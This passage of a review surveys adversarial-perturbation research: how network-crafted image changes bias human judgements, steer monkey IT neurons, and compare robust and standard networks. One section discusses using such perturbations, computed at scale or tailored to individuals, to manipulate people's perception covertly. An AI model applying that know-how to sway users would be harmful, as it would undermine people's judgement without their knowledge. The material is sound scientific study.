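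The network's 85.3% comes from the same kind of two-way choice that people made, which makes the comparison fairer. Part of the apparent gap between people and networks comes from comparing a person's slight preference with a network's outright error, but a large gap remains when both do the same task.

Inattention would pull people's rate towards 50%, but Veerabadran and colleagues think this is a minor factor. They suggest that people and networks differ because networks learn from much poorer data, learn only to classify, represent depth and distinct objects implicitly if at all, and usually lack feedback connections. They don't list batches or gradient descent among the possible causes. The experiments don't test any of these explanations, because they compare adults with trained networks without varying how either learned.

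### Which networks influence people more

If people and networks are sensitive to some of the same patterns, some networks should share more of that sensitivity than others. Veerabadran and colleagues compared two kinds of network trained on the same data, with nearly equal ImageNet accuracy (86.3% and 86.6%). One kind, convolutional networks, is loosely modelled on the visual cortex and applies small filters across the image, building up larger patterns layer by layer. The other, self-attention networks, has no such biological model and cuts the image into patches, letting every patch affect every other.

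In a repeat of Experiment 4, 51.5% of choices went in the predicted direction with perturbations from the convolutional networks and 52.5% with those from the self-attention networks, a difference too small to be sure of. Experiment 5 compared the two directly. Both versions of a photograph carried a perturbation towards the same class, one from each kind of network, and 396 people chose the version that looked more like that class. They chose the self-attention version more often, and the 95% interval for the difference was 10 to 13 percentage points.

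The researchers think shape is the reason. In a standard test, the self-attention networks relied more on shape and less on texture, with a shape bias of 46.9% compared with 41.7% for the other networks. The self-attention networks' perturbations also followed the edges of objects more closely. People tended to prefer the version whose perturbation contained stronger edges, though the correlation was only 0.16.

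Reliance on shape is a plausible explanation, but the networks also differed in other ways, and nobody varied reliance on shape alone. Experiment 5 also lacks the best control of Experiment 4. Both versions of the image are perturbed toward the same class, so a participant who preferred the picture with more visible structure would produce the same result. Asking some people to choose the version that looks less like a cat would help distinguish that preference from a perceived resemblance to a cat. The comparison between networks is evidence against the idea that people and networks agree because convolutional networks resemble the visual cortex, since the less brain-like networks did at least as well.

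### Perturbations made with robust networks

The choice of network matters far more when one of the networks compared is robust. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) computed perturbations on ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50. They recruited 119 people online and showed them the perturbed pictures for 200 milliseconds each, without a mask. People then chose among nine labels such as "dog", "frog" and "insect". The researchers corrected each person's results for random button presses, using trials with simple blue shapes to estimate how often these occurred.

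The largest perturbations allowed in the main comparison had an L2 length of 30, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Even at this size, perturbations generated from the ordinary network had only a weak effect on people. Perturbations generated from a network adversarially trained on perturbations of L2 length up to 3 made about 90% of people's answers differ from the original class.

Gaziv and colleagues could also choose the wrong answer in advance. When they aimed at a particular class, people reported it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing among nine labels. The ordinary network had no such targeted effect. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target class, within the same budget, didn't work either. The attack worked from very different starting points:

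| Starting image | People reporting the target class |
|---|---|
| Photographs like those in the training data | 60% |
| Photographs of the same classes from a different source | 51% |
| Arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media | 55% |
| Random noise | 70% |

Here people changed their answers outright rather than showing a slight preference. The effect doesn't depend on a very short glimpse, since the disruption was about the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

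But the budget is large. A length of 30 is ten times the L2 budget used to adversarially train the robust network. Spread evenly over 150,528 values, it changes each by about 20 brightness steps. An attacker could instead concentrate it on a square of about 35 × 35 pixels, changing each value there by half its full range, which might be enough to give a dog a different face. Gaziv and colleagues call the budget small because random perturbations of that length leave people's answers stable, and because two ImageNet photographs typically lie about 130 apart. But as the arithmetic of FGSM showed, random noise is a poor guide to what a chosen change of the same size can do.

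Some of these answers may therefore not be mistakes. A picture of a dog with frog-like features painted into it may no longer be simply a picture of a dog. Elsayed and colleagues would judge what it shows by asking someone with unlimited time to look, and 800 milliseconds is too short for that. If that person also says "frog", the attack could be fooling even careful observers, or it could have changed what the picture shows. The limit on pixel changes can't show which explanation is right, because it doesn't measure changes in meaning.

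The comparison between the guiding networks is more reliable because both had the same budget and task. It also shows that testing with the wrong substitute can mislead, as it did for Mądry and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network. Anyone who had used only the ordinary ResNet-50 to guide the perturbations would have concluded that human vision is stable throughout this range.

People were still less sensitive to the perturbations than the robust network. They typically needed a perturbation about twice as large as a second network, trained the same way from a different random start, before their answers changed as often. This probably overstates their advantage, because the perturbations were made for that kind of network and not for a brain. Gaziv and colleagues describe their results as lower bounds on human sensitivity for a similar reason. They also say that adversarial training gives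 a better model of the adult visual system, but they don't claim that people become robust this way.

The result fits only part of the shared-patterns account. An attack on a robust network has to change robust features, while an attack on an ordinary network can reverse faint, non-robust ones. People responded strongly to the first kind of attack and hardly at all to the second. So people and robust networks seem to share many robust features, but the evidence that people use faint ones comes mainly from the small biases in Experiments 2 to 4.

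Perturbations guided by a robust network can also make pictures easier to recognise. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) reversed the attack by changing pixels to raise a robust network's score for the correct class. People then chose the right animal from 16 options more often, and their accuracy rose with the size of the change. Ordinary image enhancement didn't help, although it altered the pixels more. Such perturbations are therefore unlikely to affect people only by damaging the image.

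Talbot and colleagues used the method to teach people to identify moth species, skin lesions and abnormal colon tissue. The training began with easier, strongly enhanced pictures and moved towards harder, unaltered ones. On new, unaltered pictures, these learners' margin above chance was 33% to 72% larger than that of people who had learned from ordinary pictures. The gain comes from both the choice of pictures and their enhancement, so it doesn't measure the effect of the perturbations alone.

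### Whether this bears on manipulation

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on both the flashed-image study and the later comparisons, says in his talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* that one of his largest fears about AI is the targeted manipulation of people. He describes losing two hours to a Twitter feed that only rearranges existing posts, and doubts that he could resist video, sound and text generated for his brain from his online history. Adversarial examples show that an attacker can control one kind of neural system very precisely with tiny changes to its input. Since the perturbations also affect people to some degree, he concludes that we should worry more about "manipulative superstimuli targeted at us".

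The experiments support part of this by showing that someone with no access to a person's brain can use networks to push her judgement in a chosen direction, with image changes she may dismiss as noise. The process is automatic, so it could run on very many images. Veerabadran and colleagues point out that an effect too weak to matter for one person could be reliable across a population. If a million people would otherwise split evenly between two options, a bias of two percentage points would change the choices of 20,000 of them.

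That figure depends on an even split, which the experiments created by giving both pictures the same content. In most decisions outside a laboratory, people have stronger reasons for one option. In the model above, a perturbation that moves an even choice by two points moves a 1% error rate by only 0.2 points. The experiments also measured judgements about what a picture looks like, and didn't test whether the perturbations changed what anyone bought, believed or did.

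Elsayed and colleagues raised the possibility that someone could alter a politician's photograph to make the politician seem more or less trustworthy. Five years later, Veerabadran and colleagues said their results suggest that an attack could make the politician look more cat-like or dog-like, but they didn't know whether it could also change how trustworthy the politician seems. Trustworthiness may be easier to shift than resemblance to a cat, because people have no firm answer to begin with, but this is untested.

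Gaziv and colleagues found much larger effects, but these don't show that hidden changes can strongly alter what people see, because a manipulator who made changes as large as theirs would lose most of the secrecy. Ordinary photo editing can also make one thing look like another. Their results are more relevant to Sohl-Dickstein's wider point that better models of human vision give more control over it. His example of an absorbing feed doesn't depend on hidden signals either, since people can see what they are watching.

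He worries most about material made for one particular person, but in each of these experiments, everyone saw pictures made with the same networks. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, tried tailoring handwritten digits to individuals. They generated ambiguous digits, such as a shape between a 3 and a 5, and recorded how each of 18 people classified about 500 of them. They then adjusted a separate network to imitate each person and used pairs of these networks to generate new digits that one person should read as, say, a 3 and the other as a 5.

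The digits split a pair between the two intended readings about 3 percentage points more often than in the first round. When they did, each person gave the answer intended for her about 12 points more often than before. A few hundred answers were therefore enough to learn something usable about how an individual sees. But Wei and colleagues drew new digits that were ambiguous from the start, with no limit on how far they could differ from an existing picture. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a small personalised change could make someone misread a clear digit.

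## Do small perturbations change the activity of neurons in the brain?

Wei and colleagues tailored their digits to individuals using only a few hundred answers from each person. With monkeys, experimenters can record the neurons themselves, fit a network to the recordings and run a white-box attack on that network. This is still a transfer attack on the brain, but the attacked network has been fitted to real neurons. Most of this work concerns the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, where each electrode records a neural site, which usually contains several neurons. A neuron's response can't be right or wrong, so a changed response isn't an adversarial example in itself.

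### Images fitted to face-selective neurons

In *Adversarial images for the primate brain*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) showed one macaque a few thousand pictures of objects and recorded 22 neurons that respond strongly to faces. They fitted a linear readout on top of a ResNet-101 network to predict the responses. They then changed the pixels of 40 photographs of human faces step by step until the predicted responses resembled the neurons' average responses to monkey faces.

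Three monkeys viewed the resulting images while the team recorded from face-selective areas. A linear classifier trained to tell human from monkey faces using only the neural responses labelled 32% to 38% of the most strongly altered human faces "monkey", depending on the animal. The rate was 32% for the macaque whose neurons the team had modelled, compared with 2.6% for unaltered human faces and 3% for faces with random noise of the same size. It was 0% for perturbations computed on the network without the neural readout, so the effect depended on fitting the network to neurons.

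Two other monkeys had learned to touch one button for human faces and another for monkey faces. They saw each picture for a full second and got about 5% of unaltered human faces wrong. One monkey chose "monkey" for 56% of the most strongly altered human faces and the other for 46%, compared with 24% for people. Only 5% of the pictures were altered faces, and the monkeys received rewards for them at random, so they had little chance to learn a special response to them.

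These are outright mistakes by animals that had time to look. But in the strongest version, a typical pixel changed by about 10 of the 255 brightness steps. That is small compared with the 84 steps by which a typical pixel differs between two of the face photographs, but far more than it takes to fool a standard network.

A revised version of the study used larger changes, of about 14 to 28 steps, and drew a more cautious conclusion. The altered images worked less well than the model predicted, and they weren't always better than a simple blend with a picture from the target class. The original blends used a random monkey face, while the revised ones used the closest match, sometimes shifted, scaled and rotated to line up with the human face. The advantage of modelling the neurons therefore depends partly on how well the monkey face in the blend is chosen and aligned.

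Yuan and colleagues also tried adversarial training on one of the monkeys. For a month they rewarded it for giving altered faces their original labels. On altered human faces it hadn't seen before, its error rate fell from 48% to 10%, close to its rate on unaltered ones. But the test faces were made with the same model and method as the training faces. The monkey may have learned to discount one kind of distortion, as networks trained with FGSM do, without becoming robust to others.

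### The sensitivity of single sites

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, tested much smaller changes, with L2 lengths of 1 to 10 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale. They wanted a number that would allow a fair comparison between a site in IT cortex and a unit in a network. If $r_i(x)$ is the response of site $i$ to image $x$, its adversarial sensitivity is

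$$s_i(x,\varepsilon)=\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\big|r_i(x)-r_i(x+\delta)\big|\qquad\qquad \tilde s_i(\varepsilon)=\frac{\mathbb E_x\big[s_i(x,\varepsilon)\big]}{\sigma_i}$$

The left-hand formula gives the largest change in response that any perturbation within the budget can cause for one image. The right-hand formula averages this change over many images and divides by $\sigma_i$, the standard deviation of the site's responses to unaltered images. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ puts sites, which respond in spikes per second, on the same scale as network units, whose outputs are in arbitrary units. Suppose a site's responses have a standard deviation of 40 spikes per second, and the worst perturbations shift them by 60 on average. Its sensitivity is then 1.5, so a small change to an image can affect the site more than swapping the image for a different one usually does.

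Nobody can compute the maximum for a living neuron, so Guo and colleagues approached it in a loop, using 21 sites in one monkey:

1. They started with a ResNet-50 that had undergone adversarial training, and added a linear readout with one output per site. At first the readout had random weights.
2. They ran 100 steps of PGD on this model for each site and image, once to raise the predicted response and once to lower it, and kept whichever perturbation had the larger predicted effect.
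3. They showed the monkey the unaltered and perturbed images in random order, each for 100 milliseconds, and counted the spikes at each site from 70 to 170 milliseconds after the image appeared.
4. They retrained the whole model on these responses and repeated the procedure the next day with new images, for six days in all.

The retraining matters because the perturbed images test the model where it is most likely to be wrong. If the model predicts a large effect and the neurons hardly react, retraining corrects the prediction, and the next day's attack can avoid that pattern. A session lasted about five hours, and an unaltered image and its perturbed version appeared 25 minutes apart on average, so adaptation to the same picture alone is unlikely to explain a difference in the neurons' responses.

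For comparison, the team attacked units in the layer before the output of three ImageNet networks. In a standard ResNet-50, perturbations changed the units' activity by more than ten times its normal spread on average. The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive, which agrees with the usual belief that brains are more robust than networks. But the units of two adversarially trained networks, a ResNet-50 and a wider version of it, were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites.

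All 21 sites responded more strongly as the budget grew from 1 to 10, so the average didn't depend on a few unusual sites. For three sites, the team also recorded extra repetitions of 100 images, and responses to most of those images increased in the same way. Sensitive directions therefore seem to exist near almost any picture.

### Why the true sensitivity could be higher

The IT figures are lower bounds, because the effect is defined by the worst of all perturbations and an experimenter can only report the worst one found. The model improved as it learned from more responses. At ε = 1, the measured effect was 2.7 times larger on the sixth day than on the second, and it may not have reached its limit. For the networks, Guo and colleagues used the true gradients, with 100 random starting points and 250 steps for each search, so those figures are probably much closer to the real maximum.

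The way they averaged the recordings also errs on the low side. Neurons give slightly different responses each time they receive the same image. If someone measures two responses and takes the absolute difference, this noise produces a positive number even when the perturbation does nothing. To avoid that, the team used the previous day's model, $f_i$, to predict the direction of each change:

$$\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\text{sign}\big(f_i(x_j)-f_i(x_j+\delta_j)\big)\,\big(r_i(x_j)-r_i(x_j+\delta_j)\big)$$

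A change in the predicted direction counts as positive and a change in the opposite direction as negative, so random noise cancels out in the average over the $M$ images. But if the model predicts the wrong direction for a real change, that change lowers the average.

The measured sensitivity of the IT sites is a lower bound, so better attacks could only make them look more sensitive. The finding that they are at least as sensitive as units in robust networks should therefore hold up, but their tenfold advantage over the standard ResNet-50 could shrink. Tenfold is roughly the largest advantage that can be attributed, from these data, to whatever the brain does differently from standard training, including how it learns.

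However, the evidence comes from one monkey, and the gap between IT and the robust networks is small. Measuring other layers or scaling the responses differently might change which appears more robust. The recordings are stronger evidence that small perturbations affect IT sites than that robust networks are now more robust than IT.

### Driving a site past its favourite images

Some IT neurons respond mainly to faces, others to hands or to particular kinds of object. For each of 17 sites, Guo and colleagues identified the ImageNet categories that produced the strongest and weakest responses, then perturbed pictures from the category with the weakest response to raise the site's response. For one site, the starting pictures were photographs of dogs.

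At ε = 10, the perturbed pictures drove the sites to an average of 310 spikes a second, compared with 216 for their most preferred categories. The pictures usually didn't look like members of the preferred category. A strong response from one of these sites is therefore poor evidence that an object from its preferred category is in view.

The paper gives two averages for the length of the smallest perturbation that made the response to a non-preferred picture match the response to preferred ones. The main text gives slightly more than 2.5. The figure caption gives 4.0, with a spread of 1.6 between sites, and gives 2.5 for the single site shown as an example. The caption is more specific, so 4.0 is the safer average to use. A perturbation of length 4.0, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by about 2.6 brightness steps.

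### Moving chosen sites and sparing the others

A perturbation that excites one site may also disturb its neighbours. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tried to control both effects. They ran six experiments in three macaques, usually with about ten sites at a time. Each experiment took two days. On the first day, they recorded responses to more than 10,000 photographs. Overnight, they fitted a robust ResNet-50 to those responses and used it to compute the perturbations. On the second day, they showed the monkey new photographs with and without the perturbations.

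In one experiment they tried to excite a single site while leaving six others alone. The results for three target sites, averaged over 50 photographs, were:

| Target site | Range for unaltered images (spikes a second) | Average for perturbed images | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54–294 | 514 | 5.4σ |
| 2 | 78–223 | 252 | 3.8σ |
| 3 | 27–164 | 152 | 3.5σ |

Here σ is the standard deviation of normal responses after a transformation that removes the correlations between sites. Two sites responded somewhat or well above their highest natural response, and the last site's average response was just below its highest natural response.

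In four other experiments, the target was a combination of sites. Write $\Delta$ for the change in activity across all $n$ recorded sites and $u$ for the chosen direction, a vector of length 1. The intended effect and the side effect are then

$$\Delta\cdot u\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\big\|\Delta-(\Delta\cdot u)\,u\big\|}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{n-1}$ makes the side effect a typical shift for each unintended direction, so its size doesn't depend on how many sites the experimenters recorded. The intended effect averaged 2.7σ, about 2.6 times the side effect for a single image.

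By that measure, the typical side effect was about 1σ in each direction, although the team had set a target of 0.1σ to 0.5σ in the model. With ten sites there are nine unintended directions, and nine shifts of 1σ combine into a vector of length 3σ, slightly longer than the intended one. The team could therefore control the activity, but with large side effects, even within a small sample of the roughly 10 million neurons in IT.

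Some of the side effects cancel over time because their direction varied from picture to picture. The intended effect stayed the same, so averaging over several images raised the ratio from 2.6 to 4.9. To imitate natural viewing, Gaziv and colleagues cut twelve snapshots into sequences of eight views, as if the eye were moving around the scene, and showed each view for 180 milliseconds. The intended effect was 2.9σ, compared with 3.2σ under the usual laboratory conditions. The response therefore doesn't seem to depend on showing images in isolated flashes, though the monkeys still held their gaze on a fixed point and the researchers computed every perturbation in advance.

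Each perturbation also had to be tailored to its picture. The model predicted that no single perturbation, added to many different photographs, could shift activity at the sites in a chosen direction. It also predicted that standard Photoshop enhancements would have little effect.

The researchers called the changes "nearly imperceptible" based on their own inspection, without testing viewers. Their method also sets no explicit limit on the total pixel change. The results show how precisely researchers can use a fitted model to steer neurons' activity, but they can't be compared with those of Guo and colleagues as a measure of sensitivity to perturbations of a given size.

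### Which network to fit

Both of these studies fitted robust networks to the neurons. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, tested whether the choice of network matters. They fitted a standard and a robust ResNet-50 to face-selective sites in two macaques, and the two models predicted responses to new photographs about equally well. They then used each model to generate eleven versions of each of ten photographs, designed to produce responses ranging from weaker to stronger than the original's.

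In the first monkey, the intended and measured responses had an average correlation of 0.86 for the robust network and 0.47 for the standard one; in the second, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.31. For images designed so that one model predicted a strong response and the other a weak one, only the robust model's predictions correlated positively with the recordings. These averages cover just five sites per monkey. The abstract *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (Wang, 2025) reports a larger experiment, which tested ten networks on neurons in five macaques, in IT and two earlier visual areas. Adversarially trained networks again produced the images that steered neurons most reliably, and those images contained more shape and less texture.

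*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince et al., 2026) explains how a model can predict neurons well and still fail to control them. When experimenters fit a readout using natural images, the data barely constrain its weights on patterns that hardly vary from image to image, such as very fine detail. Errors in those weights barely affect its predictions. But an attack changes the image in the direction of the weights, so most of the change can be in a pattern that the neuron ignores.

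A model can predict a neuron's responses to natural images accurately and still greatly overestimate the effect of a perturbation. Suppose a neuron responds to a coarse pattern $c$ and ignores a fine pattern $d$, but the model fitted to it is $c+5d$. Across natural images, $c$ has a standard deviation of 1 and $d$ of 0.01, so $5d is usually tiny and the model's predictions have a correlation of 0.999 with the neuron's responses. But a change of length 1 in the model's steepest direction consists mostly of fine detail. The model predicts that the response will rise by 5.1, and it actually rises by 0.2. A change of the same length in the coarse pattern would have raised it by 1.

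The example also fits another finding that Wang and colleagues report from their group's larger study. Some models that couldn't drive neurons could still predict which images from other models would drive them. If a better model changes only $c$, then $c+5d$ still gives the right prediction despite its faulty weight on $d$.

So even a substitute that predicts ordinary responses almost perfectly can make a brain look less sensitive than it is. This may be why perturbations from standard networks have weak effects on people. It also makes it less clear that brains share few non-robust features with standard networks, since part of the failure could come from the fitted readout rather than the network's features.

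In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) found similar differences without showing anyone a perturbed image. They fitted 14 standard networks and several robust ones to scans of brain areas that respond to faces, bodies or scenes in four people. The models predicted the scans about equally well, but perturbations with an L2 length of 5 or less changed the standard models' predictions drastically and the robust models' predictions much less. Perturbations made for one standard model also had little effect on the others, so the standard models are unlikely to all reveal the same sensitive directions in the brain.

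When the researchers allowed larger changes to the picture, the robust models produced meaningful changes. For example, the changes that raised the predicted response of a face area made parts of the picture look more like a face. Someone could test these predictions in a scanner.

McNeal and Ratan Murty argue that the fragility of the standard models suggests a difference from the brain, because people can't see such small perturbations. Guo and colleagues' recordings weaken this argument, since IT sites respond to changes that people can't detect. The standard models may still respond more strongly than the brain does. A scan also combines the activity of many neurons at each point, so its measurements could change less under perturbation than those from any single site.

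### Sensitive sites and stable perception

The IT sites responded even to perturbations with an L2 length of 1, which is smaller than changing a single pixel from black to white (1.73). When Guo and colleagues briefly showed people two pictures and asked whether they were identical, people detected perturbations of this size with 51% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The team calls this an apparent paradox because perception seems stable although the neurons it relies on are easy to disturb.

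A system can be reliable even if its units are sensitive. Robust networks have units about as sensitive as these IT sites, and they still classify many images correctly under attack. But people seem to do better than robust networks. In the study by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, perturbations had to be about twice as large to change people's answers as often as the networks'. Either something between the IT site and the person's answer reduces the effect of the perturbation, or the tests on people have missed the perturbations that would affect them most.

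Pooling could absorb some of it. Guo and colleagues attacked one site at a time, while a judgement about a picture presumably draws on many. Suppose the brain averages $N$ sites. Each site's response has a gradient of length $g$ with respect to the image, and the cosine between any two of these gradients is ρ. The gradient of the average then has length

$$g\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{N}}$$

If every site is sensitive to a different direction, ρ is zero, and an average over 100 sites is one-tenth as sensitive as a single site. If ρ is 0.1, the average keeps at least 32% of a single site's sensitivity, however many sites it includes. Averaging fully preserves the evidence about the object that the sites share.

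Artificial networks also pool signals from many units, but this doesn't make them robust. A standard ResNet-50 computes each class score from 2,048 units, and an attacker who targets the score can push many of them at once. Pooling explains why an attack on one site needn't change what a monkey sees, but it doesn't guarantee protection against an attack on the judgement itself. Yuan and colleagues altered faces to target the pattern across 22 neurons, and these faces did change monkeys' choices, although the perturbations were larger.

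Gaziv and colleagues suggest a related possibility, that many different patterns of activity in IT produce the same percept. Later areas might not respond to some of the changes in activity that the attacks cause. But the monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a dot, so their behavior could not show whether the pictures looked different to them.

Feedback might also correct the response later than these experiments measured. Guo and colleagues and Gaziv and colleagues stopped counting spikes 170 milliseconds after a picture appeared. A later correction would fit Elsayed and colleagues' finding that their perturbations biased people's fastest answers but not their slowest. Averaging over several glimpses wouldn't be enough if each glimpse contained a perturbation with the same target, because the intended effect survived in the eight-view sequences.

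Researchers can also study what happens between IT and behaviour by stimulating neurons directly. *How does the macaque brain detect optogenetic perturbation of inferotemporal neurons?* describes experiments in which researchers make IT neurons light-sensitive, activate them with light, and test whether the monkey notices. Monkeys detect the stimulation worst when there is no image on the screen. One explanation the researchers consider is that circuits within IT suppress the extra activity. Another is that the neurons fire, but their signal doesn't reach the threshold of the areas that receive it. Either mechanism could filter out an adversarial disturbance. But monkeys detect the stimulation better when an image is present, as one always is in an adversarial attack, so the filter may be weak during an attack.

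The remaining possibility is that perception is less robust than it seems. The experiments on behaviour and on single sites have mostly used perturbations of very different sizes:

| Study | What changed | L2 length | Brightness steps per value, if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | IT sites, smallest budget | 1 | 0.7 |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | people's choices, by about 2 points | at most 3 | at most 2 |
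| Guo and colleagues | IT sites, non-preferred images match preferred ones | about 4 | 2.6 |
| Guo and colleagues | IT sites, beyond their preferred images | 10 | 6.6 |
| Yuan and colleagues, original version | monkeys' choices, about half of the time | about 15 | 10 |
| Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo | people's answers, about 90% of the time | 30 | 20 |
| Elsayed and colleagues | people's answers to flashed pictures, by a few points | at most 49 | at most 32 |

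The lengths are for images with three colour channels of 224 × 224 values each. Guo and colleagues point out that above a length of about 20, an attacker can change people's answers without any model, by pasting a different object into the picture. Results at that size therefore provide little evidence about whether small perturbations can change perception.

For perturbations below a length of 10, the evidence on people comes mainly from the small biases that Veerabadran and colleagues found. They used perturbations made on ordinary networks that hadn't been fitted to the participants. At the IT sites, four more days of fitting made the smallest perturbations 2.7 times as effective, so a better attack might also show that human judgements are more sensitive. Guo and colleagues propose running the same kind of loop on behaviour, refitting a model to people's answers after each round. This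 would be slower than fitting to neural recordings, because each picture would yield one button press instead of 21 spike counts.

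## Do people and robust networks classify the same images alike?

Experimenters who want to fool people have to compute their attacks on networks until someone runs Guo and colleagues' loop on behaviour. They can find only errors that people and networks share, so it matters how similarly the two classify images. Ordinary photographs are a weak test of this because any accurate classifier agrees with people on most of them, so researchers have turned to stranger images.

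### Guessing a network's label

A fooling image is a pattern that a network confidently labels as an object people don't see in it. For example, a network labelled a collection of crossed red lines a "baseball". Fooling images aren't adversarial examples in the strict sense, because they aren't made by applying a limited change to a correctly labelled picture.

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone asked people to guess which label a network had given to each of 48 fooling images. In other experiments they used altered digits, photographs and computer-generated objects. They mostly reported how many people agreed with the network more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and worked out the average agreement:

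| Images and task | Options | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, network's label or a random one | 2 | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Fooling images, network's first or second choice | 2 | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Fooling images, guess the network's label | 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images, "What is this?" | 48 | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Images like television static | 8 | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
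| Altered digits, original digit excluded | 9 | 89% | 16% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small patch of noise | 2 | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Objects with altered surface textures | 2 | 83% | 60% | 50% |

The two percentages measure different things. With 48 images and 48 labels, a person who guesses blindly will match the network once on average, so Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as above chance, along with half of those who had exactly one. As Dujmović and colleagues point out, this method would put about 45% of blind guessers above chance. The 88% and 90% in the table are far higher than that, so the agreement is real but slight. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched the network on even half of the images.

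A few images account for much of the agreement. One of these, which the network labelled "chainlink fence", looks like a chain-link fence. For 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance.

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using a colour or a curve to rule out unlikely labels. One image contains a glowing orange curve, and the network labels it "volcano". That label is easy to guess when the other three are random, but not when they are "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The researchers tested people on ten of the fooling images with four labels each, so chance was 25%. People chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random, but only 28.5% when the alternatives fitted the picture. The researchers deliberately made the test hard by picking the fitting labels by eye, but the network had those labels available too and still gave its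 own label more than 99% confidence.

In their other experiments, the choice of image mattered just as much:

- For the same ten categories, people agreed with the network well above chance on the fooling image that most resembled its category, and below chance on the one that least resembled it. The network was equally confident about both.
- Agreement was 26% for images made to fool ImageNet networks, with ten labels to choose from, but close to the 10% expected from guessing for images made to fool MNIST networks.
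- The team also made new noise-like images with a gradient attack. People who had to pick the one of three that matched a given category did no better than chance, and no single image did reliably better either.
- Twenty images fooled at least nine of ten networks, yet people still chose the networks' label less often than chance when the alternatives fitted the picture.

People can see some of the features that determine a network's label, but those features rarely lead them to choose the same label. Zhou and Firestone allow for this when they distinguish looking like something from appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one, whereas a network outputs a label in either case.

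The dispute matters less for small perturbations. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could decipher changes spread thinly over every pixel, and suggest that the reason may be the limits of the eye rather than a different way of recognising objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that these limits can't explain most of the disagreement between people and networks, since many attacks make changes that people see clearly but ignore.

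### Images that a network treats as the same

These experiments used ordinary networks. There is better evidence that robust networks resemble people, because perturbations made with them change people's answers much more strongly. But robustness only means that a network ignores small changes that people also ignore, and the network may also ignore other changes that people would notice.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for such changes in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They recorded a network's activity at one layer in response to a photograph, then adjusted the pixels of a random-noise image until it produced almost the same activity at that layer. They call the result a model metamer. Every later layer depends only on the matched one, so the network gives the metamer the same label as the photograph.

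Many such images can exist for a network. If each of the 2,048 units in its last layer before the output were a weighted sum of an image's 150,528 values, the layer would respond to at most 2,048 independent directions of change in the image and ignore at least 148,480 others. Real layers aren't linear, but they also discard most of the information in the image, and people don't necessarily discard the same parts.

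People viewed the metamers briefly and sorted them into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Metamers from the early layers of ten standard networks closely resembled the photographs, and people could recognise them. Metamers from the last layers often looked like noise, and people did little better than chance. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, so training with labels isn't the whole cause.

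Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, while training with random perturbations of the same size didn't. But people still recognised late-layer metamers from robust networks less well than natural photographs. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and how often people recognised the metamers was 0.31, which could be chance ($p = 0.099$). Feather and colleagues also compared a network that began with the V1 model with one that smoothed its signals before reducing their resolution. The two were about equally robust, but people recognised the smoothing network's metamers much more often.

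Other networks also had trouble with the metamers that people couldn't recognise, so much of what a network ignores seems peculiar to that network rather than a general difference between machines and people. People might have peculiarities of their own, but nobody can make a person's metamers without access to the activity in her brain. Feather and colleagues think such peculiarities are unlikely to explain the gap, because changes to training and architecture made the networks less peculiar. Those changes show that a system can recognise objects with fewer peculiarities, but they don't show how many a brain has.

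### Setting two classifiers against each other

Metamers reveal what one network ignores. To find out which of several networks is most like a person, an experimenter needs images on which the networks give different answers. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, made them to order. A controversial stimulus is an image made so that two models classify it differently with high confidence. If model $A$ should see class $a$ and model $B$ should see class $b$, the image's score is

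$$c(x)=\min\big\{p_A(a\mid x),\;1-p_A(b\mid x),\;p_B(b\mid x),\;1-p_B(a\mid x)\big\}$$

where $p_A(a\mid x)$ is the probability that model $A$ gives to class $a$. The score is high only if each model detects its own class and rejects the other's. Suppose $A$ gives 0.95 to "7" and 0.02 to "3", while $B$ gives 0.90 to "3" and 0.10 to "7". The score is then 0.90. If $B$ raised its probability for "7" to 0.60, the score would fall to 0.40. Golan and colleagues started from random noise, followed the gradient of this score and kept images that reached at least 0.75.

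In the behavioural experiments, it was unclear whether large perturbations had changed the correct label along with the picture. Controversial stimuli avoid this problem because nobody has to assume what the correct label is. The two models label the image differently, so at least one model's label must differ from whatever label people choose.

Thirty people judged images made with nine MNIST models, and 60 judged images made with seven CIFAR-10 models. They rated how likely each digit or object was to be present, and could rate all of them at zero. Controversial images, made so that two models would label them differently, usually meant nothing to people when both models were standard networks. On CIFAR-10, the two adversarially trained networks predicted people's ratings better than the standard networks did. A hybrid model, which had learned which images are likely to occur as well as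 how to label them, did better still, though not clearly so on the controversial images alone. No model predicted a person's ratings as well as the average ratings of other people did.

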